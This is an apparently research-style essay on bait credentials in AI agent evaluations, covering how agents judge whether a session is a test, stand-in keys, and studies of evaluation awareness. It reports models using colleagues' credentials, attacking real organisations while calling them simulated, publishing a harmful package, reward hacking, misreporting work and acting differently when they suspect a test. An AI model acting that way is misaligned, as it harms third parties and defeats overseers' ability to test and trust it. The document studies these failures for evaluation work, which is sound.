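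The drop in the second row is large compared with the newest models' starting rates. If the figures refer to the same set of scenarios as the main results, a model that began at no more than 32% and fell by at least 23 points ended at 9% or less. The model that started at 21% must be the exception, since it could not have fallen that far. This would mean that the newer models reached outside mostly when text encouraged them to look around. Such text has much the same effect as the note about the colleague's token, although it names no particular secret.

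Stating the rules had the strongest effect. Among other things, they forbade reading the host machine's files and using credentials unrelated to the task, and they required the model to stop and report if it needed something it hadn't been given. According to Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models then reached outside about 2% of the time or less. Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of cases. Every model's rate fell by at least 68%, so Mythos 5 must have started at roughly 70% or higher.

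Adding an explicit instruction such as "use only the credentials for your task" is an easy way to make real use safer, but it changes what a test measures. If the payments company had included that instruction, most recent models would probably leave the admin token alone. But the evaluators would have measured whether the agent obeys a rule it has just read, and they may have wanted to know what it does when the instructions don't mention credentials.

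### The dilemma of findable bait

Siren's designers made the way out easy to find because a test of temptation needs the agent to meet the temptation. The difficulty this creates for anyone who uses bait rests on three premises:

1. Bait measures nothing in a session where the agent never finds it.
2. A secret that is easy to find looks as if somebody placed it.
3. An agent rarely reaches a secret that is well hidden.

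If all three are true, evaluators have to choose between many sessions with a suspicious agent and a few sessions with an unsuspecting one.

The first premise is close to true by definition. Let f be the share of sessions in which the agent finds the bait, and r the share of those sessions in which it uses it. The overall rate of use is

u = f × r

Suppose an agent uses the admin token in 4 of 100 sessions. If it found the token in all 100, r is 4%, but if it found the token in only ten, r is 40%. Evaluators can work out f from the record of the agent's commands, but in the second case they would be judging its restraint on only ten sessions. Those ten would also be unrepresentative, since the agent is more likely to find the token in sessions where it reads widely in other people's files. The premise also leaves out the search itself, which is informative too. Evaluators may want to know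 whether an agent opens a colleague's command history at all, and Siren counts looking outside separately.

The second premise is the weakest. A secret arouses suspicion when it is convenient, not merely easy to find. The database password is very easy to find, but it doesn't look planted because it serves a function.

A secret that looks planted doesn't always spoil a test. Four of the 15 challenges in Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* consist of finding planted credentials, so it makes little difference if the agent realises that somebody hid them on purpose. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a very convenient lure, a decoy service that offers to help attacking agents reach their objectives. In the company's own trials, with many different models, the agents fell for it every time. Thinkst sells decoys, so it has an interest in this result. Its agents also had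 orders to attack, so the trials aren't evidence about an agent that has to decide whether it may use a colleague's token. They do suggest that convenience alone won't stop an agent from taking something it has reason to want.

The third premise depends on how the agent searches. Lim and Neo kept their planted credential inconspicuous, and the agent missed it in some sessions but hardly ever hinted at suspicion. Siren made its flaws easy to find, and the models suspected a test in 29% to 67% of scenarios. The two projects illustrate opposite sides of the dilemma, but they used different models and counted suspicion differently, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much easy-to-find flaws increase suspicion.

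Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* made the harmful option quite hard to miss. Its researchers were looking for situations that would lead models to harmful acts such as blackmail, and deliberately left the models no other way to reach their goals. Siren uses an impossible task for a similar purpose. But Anthropic advises the outside organisations that run its hacking tests to confirm that every challenge is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way. It also flagged more than a tenth of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. A model trained on some of these may take a blocked task with a shortcut beside it for another faulty exercise, although this is only a guess.

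### Ways around it

One response is to plant many secrets, only a few of which matter. If the payments company's server holds 20 credentials, the admin token no longer stands out. But the evaluators must then get all 20 right. If each credential has a 5% chance of an obvious fault and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of n credentials has such a fault is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three credentials and 64% for 20. Some faults will be harmless, since a dead key is much less noticeable among 20 than among three. However, a mistake in the program that generates the keys could affect all of them at once, which is worse than the formula suggests.

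Longer tasks give the agent more chances to find well-hidden bait, but also more chances to notice something wrong. As a rough model, suppose that each command has a 0.5% chance of revealing the bait and, independently, a 0.5% chance of revealing a giveaway. After 100 commands, the agent has found the bait in about 39% of sessions, and the bait came before any giveaway in 80% of those. After 500 commands, it has found the bait in 92% of sessions, but the bait came first in only 54% of those. The number of usable sessions, where the bait came first, still rises from about 32 to 50 in every hundred. Longer tasks are therefore worth running if the evaluators have the budget for them and can tell afterwards which sessions a giveaway spoiled. Making giveaways rarer increases the number of usable sessions at any task length.

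Using a real codebase addresses several placement clues at once, because it already contains years of edits, settings that the code uses, abandoned scripts and a believable amount of clutter. Kissane and colleagues, for example, used resources from real deployments to make their audits more realistic. The planted credential is still an addition, though, and may be the only item in the project with no history. If the code is public, a model may have memorized the original and detect the difference. Private code avoids that problem, but evaluators have to remove the company's real secrets first, and a careless clean-up leaves a row of placeholders next to one intact token.

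The most promising approach is probably to give the bait a real use. Suppose the colleague at the payments company wrote a nightly script that reverses the day's duplicate refunds, using the admin token from its settings file. An agent investigating duplicate refunds has good reason to read that script, so it will probably find the token. The script needs the token to run, and its edit history shows the colleague working on it over several months. This setup still meets the first two conditions of convenience but not the third.

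The agent might reasonably see running the script as part of fixing the problem, so to score this as misuse, evaluators need to give it a visible limit, such as a comment in the script saying that the colleague must manually approve any run. The more plainly they state that limit, the more the test measures whether the agent follows a written rule.

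## How much a suspicious credential proves, and the errors in both directions

An odd-looking key at the payments company is some evidence that the agent is being tested, but often weaker evidence than it seems, because real servers also contain dead keys, half-filled settings files and passwords in careless places. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often such clues turn up in tests than in real use.

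### The likelihood ratio

The strength of a clue is the ratio of two probabilities:

LR = P(clue | test) / P(clue | real use)

A clue's likelihood ratio is the share of tests in which an agent would come across the clue, divided by the share of real sessions in which it would. If the ratio is 1, the clue is equally common in both settings and proves nothing.

To use the ratio, the agent has to express its starting belief as odds, meaning the probability of a test divided by the probability of real use. Then

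posterior odds = prior odds × LR

where the posterior odds are the odds after seeing the clue. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% chance that it is in a test, which is odds of 1 to 9. Nobody seems to have measured how common particular giveaways are, so the rates in these two cases are only illustrative:

- The cloud key turns out to be dead. If 60% of test containers have a dead key and 30% of real development servers do, the ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 9, and the probability of a test is 2/11, or about 18%.
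- The settings of a running service include a GitHub token whose characters are the digits and the alphabet in order. If 20% of test containers have such a token and 1% of real servers do, the ratio is 20. The odds become 20 to 9, and the probability is 20/29, or about 69%.

Even after the stronger clue, there is a 31% chance that the company is real. The starting point matters as much as the clue does:

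| Probability of a test beforehand | After a clue with ratio 2 | After a clue with ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |

An estimate of how likely a session is to be a test should start with the share of similar sessions that are tests. That share may be well under 10% for an agent that thousands of companies use for routine programming, but it is close to 100% for an agent that has just been told to break into a fictional company.

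The rule also applies when a clue is absent. If the agent checks the server and finds no badly made token, the ratio is 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, and the probability that it is in a test falls only from 10% to about 8%. Evaluators who fix a giveaway therefore keep the agent's suspicion from rising but can't lower it much.

### Clues that share a cause

If two clues are independent, their ratios multiply. Clues about credentials seldom are.

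Developers make settings files by copying a template, and if they forget to fill it in, they leave all its lines blank together. Three unfilled lines are therefore about as strong evidence of a test as one. Suppose an unfilled line appears in half of test containers and a tenth of real servers, a likelihood ratio of 5, and an agent starts with a 10% probability that it is in a test. If it finds three unfilled lines, the ratio is still about 5, and the probability of a test rises to about 36%. An agent that treated the lines as independent would multiply the three ratios to get 125 and conclude that the probability was 93%.

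In general, the agent should weigh a second clue by how likely it was given the first:

P(second clue | first clue, test) / P(second clue | first clue, real use)

With the template, both of these probabilities are close to 1, so the second and third lines add almost nothing.

The multiplication fails because the faults also occur together on real servers. If they occurred together only in tests, three of them would be stronger evidence than the product suggests. For example, keys for five unrelated services might all follow the same invented pattern because one evaluator's script wrote them all. A real company's keys would have come from five different issuers, so an innocent explanation is harder to find. The agent has to consider whether a single ordinary act of carelessness could explain everything it has seen.

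The same goes for evidence that the company is real, so twenty well-formed keys don't count as independent signs if they all came from one generator.

### How untidy real systems are

A clue's likelihood ratio is its frequency in tests divided by its frequency in real use. The frequency in tests can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the frequency in real use. If half of real servers are messy enough to contain a clue, its ratio is at most 2, even if every test contains it. A ratio of 20 requires a clue that appears on no more than 5% of real servers.

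Real credentials are often poorly managed. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 AWS keys leaked in public places, such as code histories and container images, still worked in a re-check on August 10, 2026. AWS disclosed the creation date of 2,903 of the working keys. Their median age was five years, and only 25 had been created in the previous 30 days.

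The 88% figure measures how long leaked keys keep working, because Truffle Security's scanners had confirmed that every key in the sample worked when they first found it. It doesn't mean that 88% of the keys in old scripts and settings files work, since most of the dead keys an agent finds on a real server would never have entered the sample.

Still, the results undercut several reasons for thinking that a key must be a plant. Companies sometimes leak very powerful keys, and 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's AWS account. Companies also don't always cancel a key after the leak is discovered. AWS had already flagged and restricted 929 of the 7,590 users whose ordinary (non-root) keys still worked, 112 of them at least three years earlier.

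A key isn't suspicious just because it opens an almost empty account. The median account whose bill the researchers could read had spent three cents in July. Truffle Security concludes that the typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment, so nobody bothers to replace it.

The study also gives reason to doubt that a long random-looking string must be a published sample if a model recognises it. Truffle Security found 8,482 working AWS keys in public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Most of those datasets were copies of public code repackaged for training AI, so a real key could be in a model's training data, and the model could recognise it just as it recognises a sample.

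Placeholders and default passwords are harder to quantify because no comparable count of them in real repositories or containers appears to exist, partly because the companies that count secrets look for ones that work and discard the rest. The denominator for an unfilled line or a password like `postgres` is surely not small, but it could be 10% or 60%, and the ratio depends heavily on which.

At least some credentials that look planted are real. When Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems by mistake in 2026, weak passwords were among the reasons they could, according to Anthropic. On one outside party's machine, a model found a password listed in a file, and it gave the model administrator access. The password was easy to find and provided just the access the model lacked, but no evaluator had planted it.

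Anthropic reports that the real company that shared its name with a fictional target had entries such as "ctf@example.com" in its user database. CTF stands for "capture the flag", the type of hacking exercise the model was doing, and "example" is a typical placeholder word. The entries looked like strong evidence of a test, but the database was real. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there earlier.

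### Stand-in keys

A stand-in key looks like proof of a staged environment, but companies also use stand-in keys in ordinary products, for good reasons. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The operator keeps the real key outside the container and puts a dummy value in the environment variable where a program expects it, because many programs refuse to start if that variable is empty.
2. The program sends a request with the dummy in it, and the proxy swaps in the real key for the service that the request is going to.
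3. The service sees a valid key and answers. The agent receives the answer without ever having held anything worth stealing.

Docker's sandboxes for coding agents work this way, and they are a product for ordinary developers, not a test.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the main reason for keeping real keys away from an agent: nobody can extract a credential that never enters the sandbox. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, instructions that looked routine. They included a request to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Since the instructions came from the user, the model had little reason to object.

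Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a related method without swapping keys. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the isolated machine that runs Claude's code gets its own limited token for each session. A proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and lets through only requests that carry this token. Anthropic added the proxy after outsiders showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents using an attacker's key.

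An agent in Cowork could find a valid Anthropic key in the user's folder, try it, and have the proxy reject it. The rejection wouldn't prove that the key is fake, or that the agent is in an evaluation, because the proxy's interception is a normal part of a product that people use for real work.

Tests follow much the same practice. Anthropic asks outside organisations that run its hacking evaluations to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment. An agent should therefore expect a dummy key in a well-run test and, increasingly, in a well-run product.

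Suppose 80% of tests and 10% of real deployments use stand-in keys. The ratio is 8, so an agent that saw a 10% chance it was being tested should raise that to 47% when it finds one. If these products spread and the share of real deployments rises to 60%, the ratio drops to 1.3 and the agent should only go up to 13%, even though the tests haven't changed. A model that learned what normal deployments look like before the products spread would still use a ratio close to 8.

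A proxy could explain a dummy key only for services it could plausibly handle, such as the model's provider or a code host. It wouldn't explain a dead admin token in a colleague's command history. If the proxy's address includes the name of a testing institute, the address itself suggests a test.

### Real systems taken for props

If an agent believes a planted credential is real, the evaluators get the behaviour they wanted to see. But if it assumes a real credential was planted, it may damage a real system while believing that nothing is at stake.

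In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during hacking evaluations. Prompted by OpenAI's recent announcement that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six of those runs and three organisations. The models were supposed to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target, and their instructions wrongly said that they had no internet access.

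Three models were involved, and they reasoned differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the company that shared its fictional target's name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates and because the date was in 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. When security scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors.
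- An internal research model treated the machines it reached as part of the exercise for most of its run. Later it noticed that one of them belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic initially thought the three incidents were closer to failures of the test's set-up than of the models' alignment. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. The company was somewhat reassured that the most recent model had stopped by itself, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

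### What the later analysis found

Anthropic changed its mind in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now saw two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness, with varying severity.

The best evidence of bias comes from comparing how Mythos 5 interpreted command outputs during its run with how separate copies of the same model judged each output without any context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly read the incoming evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. It described what it saw as part of the simulation at 72% of steps and ignored the issue at the rest. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet, but its earlier conclusions influenced how it read each new piece of evidence.

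The model's argument from the date, which also turned up in Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises, got the likelihood ratio wrong. In 2026, practically every working real computer shows a date in 2026, so the denominator, the probability of seeing such a date on a real computer, is about 1, and the date can't favour a simulation. The model's argument from the certificates was no better, because it treated its own failure to recognise them as a fact about the internet.

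The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% some 180 steps later and to near zero by the time it published the package. Little it had seen in between justified such confidence that real systems were safe. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, instead of 13%, when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read.

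The internal research model did better, but by less than its decision to stop had suggested. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) working out whether the internet it had reached was real. In its written reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When they replayed the moment when it had backed off, it backed off again within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

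Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, usually identifying the target as real but wrongly judging that it had permission. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often the model went on to access the site (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining access was only reading.

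In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model assumed in 87% of its written reasoning that the machines it was attacking belonged to the exercise, though it never described its environment as simulated. It had tried to abandon the task once its target became unreachable, but the command for giving up didn't work.

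All four models were in fact in a test. A model can be right about that and still be wrong about a particular system or password, because some of what it can reach during a test may be real. Mythos 5, for example, correctly believed it was in an exercise but extended that belief to the internet outside it. A suspicious credential therefore has one likelihood ratio for "this is a test" and another for "this database is fake", and the second depends on how well the evaluators sealed the container.

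Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which could bias models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 had no credit card of its own but could see a colleague's. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, but used it anyway on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, which was true. A model that has been right about this thousands of times in training will start with a very high prior that it is in a sandbox, which will be wrong at a real payments company.

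The problem also arises when testers give a model internet access on purpose, as the UK's AISI did with Mythos 5 in July 2026. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). In the most detailed case, it wrongly decided that a stranger's software project on GitHub belonged to its target. In its reasoning, it treated the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real people. AISI found that the model often called real targets simulated to justify its actions, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. It also often acknowledged that it might cause harm and continued anyway, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

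METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic concerns the pace of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the hacking investigation.

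Credentials played some part in these incidents. At about its thirtieth step, Mythos 5 reached the real internet with credentials it had found inside the exercise, which was a failure of containment. But there is no sign that a fake-looking key led the model to believe the internet was simulated. Its instructions already described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, and the arguments it added concerned dates, certificates and the behaviour of other systems. The incidents show that a model can be wrong about what is staged and that its mistake can harm others, but they are not evidence that planted credentials cause the mistake.

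### How sure an agent would need to be

The researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it said 5%. They then asked why it was going ahead if there was a 5% chance of harming somebody. Though it had received no new evidence, it replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less.

Even 1 or 2% may be too much. Let q be the probability that the target is real, H the harm from going ahead if it is, and G the benefit of going ahead if it is a prop. On average, going ahead does more good than harm only if

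(1 − q) × G > q × H, which means q < G / (G + H)

Suppose the harm of using a real credential would be 100 times as large as the benefit of using a fake one in a test. Using the credential is then worthwhile only if q, the probability that it is real, is below about 1%. The benefit is usually small, because the agent gains only a finished exercise.

The same calculation applies to the admin token for the live refund system. If misusing it at a real company would again do 100 times as much harm as using it in a test would do good, the agent needs odds of more than 100 to 1 that it is in a test to justify using it. From a 10% prior, that takes a likelihood ratio above 900, so the clue would have to appear in fewer than one in 900 real sessions. The badly made GitHub token has a ratio of only 20, and several such tokens from the same script would add little evidence. Even this calculation favors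 using the token, because it assumes that using a colleague's token without permission would be fine in a test. An agent that would leave the token alone in either case doesn't need to work out whether it is in a test.

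## Whether agents that notice the staging behave differently

A badly made cloud key could change what an agent does with an admin token, but only if the agent notices the flaw, takes it as a sign of a test, and shows more or less restraint when it thinks it is being tested. The agent may say in its written reasoning that it suspects a test, but it may also act on a suspicion it never states, or state one without changing its behavior.

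An average over all sessions can hide much of the effect of suspicion on agents' behavior. Suppose agents use an admin token in 20% of sessions when they suspect nothing and in 10% when they suspect a test. If a placeholder makes only 30% of agents suspicious, the overall rate falls from 20% to 17%. Evaluators comparing those averages might conclude that the placeholder had little effect, although it halved the rate among the agents that became suspicious.

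### Measuring what a model has noticed

Researchers usually measure whether a model has noticed a test by having a second model read its reasoning text and flag any statement that the situation is a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting rate a lower bound and cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone relying on the reasoning text would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

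Asking the model afterwards catches more, but the question itself suggests a test, and the answer doesn't show what the model believed while it was working. The answers can also be badly calibrated. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), its scores bunched at a few values, and it sometimes confidently rated real programming sessions as tests.

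They preferred the realism win rate. A judge model sees one test transcript and one real transcript and picks the more realistic one, and the win rate is how often it picks the test. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test 50% of the time. The result depends on the judge and on which real transcripts the researchers use. The judge also has an easier job than the agent, because it knows that one of the two is a test. One of the researchers therefore called this kind of comparison a potentially loose upper bound on awareness, in the discussion under Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*.

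Internal probes use a pattern in the model's activity to distinguish tests from ordinary use. To find out how well they work on individual answers, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to discuss tests in its reasoning. They then tried ten simple probes and two more elaborate kinds of readout, all built without knowledge of what the sign meant. None predicted the sign reliably, although the setting should have been easy because the model mostly reacted to conspicuous cues such as exam-style questions. Without extra instructions, the model marked 91% of its answers on one general-knowledge quiz but about 1% or fewer on two tests of agents, so the result provides little evidence about agents in containers.

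Probes can also find information in a model's activity that the model isn't using to answer. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reworded test prompts until the models' own guesses about them fell below chance, but probes still separated the prompts almost perfectly.

In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored high enough to count as showing this influence, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting the direction or size of the change in behaviour. To estimate those, researchers have to vary the clue, keep everything else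 the same, and compare what the agents do.

### Real files around an invented task

Kissane and colleagues came fairly close to such a comparison. They used Petri, in which a model called the auditor invents the scenario. The auditor normally also plays the user and makes up the system prompt, tools, code and command results. They gave the auditor a library of real prompts, tools and code to copy or adapt.

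The main scenarios tested for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a task marked as done. In each of the five, the user asks for a bug fix and tells the model not to change the tests, but one test is impossible to pass honestly. Sonnet 4.5 served as the auditor, the model under test and the judge. The researchers ran 50 audits with each setup and compared them with real Claude Code sessions.

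The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Giving the auditor the real prompts and tools without the code also helped substantially. Stated suspicion fell, and the 0-to-10 ratings improved. For one scenario, the researchers counted how often the judge's reasons mentioned each of four signs of a test. Three became rarer, including "too clean", which fell substantially. Inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. A real container running real commands wouldn't produce these inconsistencies.

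Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly in the more realistic audits. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, the rate was slightly higher in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

This is weak evidence that realism makes no difference. With 50 audits in each group, a true fall from 20% to 10% would reach significance less than a third of the time. The tests were also still quite recognisable, with a win rate of 32.8%, and the researchers suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident either way. They also did not vary credentials separately, so any keys in the borrowed code were added along with everything else.

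Better files also did little to make an implausible scenario seem real. In this scenario, Sonnet 4 learned that a newer model was about to replace it, and it had the chance to prevent the shutdown. Even with real prompts, tools and code available, the realism win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real files raised it to only 19.3%. An agent that finds the controls of a live refund system while fixing a bug might also be suspicious because the situation is implausible, even if the token looks real.

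When the judge compared pairs of real transcripts, it also tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as the tests and to rate ordinary Claude Code sessions as the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A model with Sonnet 4.5's bias could therefore mistake a real emergency at the payments company for a test.

### More realism, different misbehaviour

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two other ways of improving Petri. The first, critique refinement, works on each of the auditor's moves:

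1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next move.
2. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. They do this twice.
3. Another copy compares the versions in pairs, and the auditor continues with the winner.

The second technique, called DISH, runs the model inside real agent software such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match the product's. In each case, a copy of the model being tested judged the realism.

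| Model under test | Win rate before and after critique refinement | Win rate before and after DISH, coding scenarios only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | Not among the models tested | 1% → 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

In coding scenarios, combining the two worked better than either one alone for every model, but most of these figures are far from 50%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the test more than 90% of the time.

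After critique refinement, a judge's score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. The audits themselves had become longer, more gradual and less blunt, so the higher scores don't show that the three models had been hiding something. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, whereas it had refused when the older audits made the harm obvious. Opus 4.8 more often misreported what it had done during long tasks. GPT-5.5 had scored badly before largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It had taken these steps when it found documented wrongdoing and could not reach a human, and the realistic audits no longer combined the two.

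Because realism and temptation changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from a weaker suspicion of being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of compute to run longer audits with many branches. The worst branches showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did, but were less realistic. The researchers recommend longer, branching audits when the main goal is to find misbehaviour in current models, which in their view rarely appear to game evaluations.

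### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

Earlier work had made the opposite case. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan et al., 2025) reported that a reasoning model sometimes recognised ordinary safety tests without any hint and then behaved more safely, and that larger models did this more. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when Anthropic researchers later that year suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This comes closest to directly linking an impression of fakeness to behaviour, though suppressing a feature may have side effects.

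*AutoHoney* describes an automated way of planting opportunities for scheming, such as a chance to sabotage oversight during a routine code change, in four production codebases. The researchers gave the models a conflicting goal through instructions or planted documents. Even a pointless goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, produced substantial scheming. Awareness of the test typically suppressed scheming, but in some notable cases a model recognised the test and schemed anyway. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the result shows that awareness can restrain a model that has a reason to scheme, but not how often a model without such a goal would behave differently.

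In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line telling them that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one environment, and calls it very tentative.

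OpenAI's researchers got a different result when they announced a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The figures in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) come from a test of whether agents respect warnings and from anonymised records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models said they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

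Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads). This makes sense, because an agent that mistakes a warning for an attack has a reason to ignore it.

Hsu and Arnesen then tested this by varying what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the right or the wrong objective changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line stated both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour.

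The tests matched real cases only roughly, and the comparison covered just six models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns more generally that a model's awareness of being tested can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. It also says that stronger models are better at spotting synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so an environment that fooled one generation may not fool the next. The tests were still somewhat useful, because models that scored better on them also tended to do better in real use.

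Anthropic wrote that the hints of evaluation awareness it had seen in Opus 4.8 appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic intends to keep safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

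### Caution when watched, licence when nothing is real

Awareness of a test can shift the results in opposite directions, depending on what the model thinks the test is. A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks evaluators are checking its honesty, but it may ignore the rules it normally follows if it thinks it is playing a game.

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examines Gemini's behaviour in three environments: a set of tasks with an ethical conflict, a number-guessing game with the answer in a readable file, and a story that invited blackmail. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and classified what it took the situation to be. Gemini acted unethically less often when it thought it was in a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was in a puzzle, a test of ability or a simulation. In one run, it called the task a "classic AI ethics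 test" but then falsified the data because it also considered the task "an incredibly clever puzzle". Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the belief caused the behaviour. Gemini might have preferred to see a puzzle in runs where it was already inclined to cheat.

Nayan and colleagues have experimental evidence, though from chat rather than agents. They gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by up to 30 percentage points. Saying that it was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, and saying that a grader would assess the answer had a similar effect, lowering it by 4.8. The increase in compliance therefore came from the suggestion that the situation wasn't real, rather than from the prospect of being assessed.

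The agent tests fit this account. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that awareness of being tested usually made Gemini safer, but sometimes Gemini concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it was supposed to pass. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from one scenario reduced sabotage. The researchers declined to say which effect dominates, because that would depend on the scenarios chosen. GLM 5.2 tried creative hacks outside its task after interpreting its broken proxy as part of a test of its ability, although Slocum and colleagues don't think awareness was the main cause of the misbehaviour they found.

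Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested OpenAI's model in simulated hacking exercises. In 29% of runs, it tried to insert malicious code into a software project outside the exercise. They believe that awareness of the simulation may have driven some of this behavior. Some of the faults the model pointed out in the simulation were real, such as a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, but others were not. It once miscounted the characters in a file's fingerprint, a long string much like a key, and mistook its own error for a flaw in the environment. An agent could similarly mistake a correctly formed credential for a fake.

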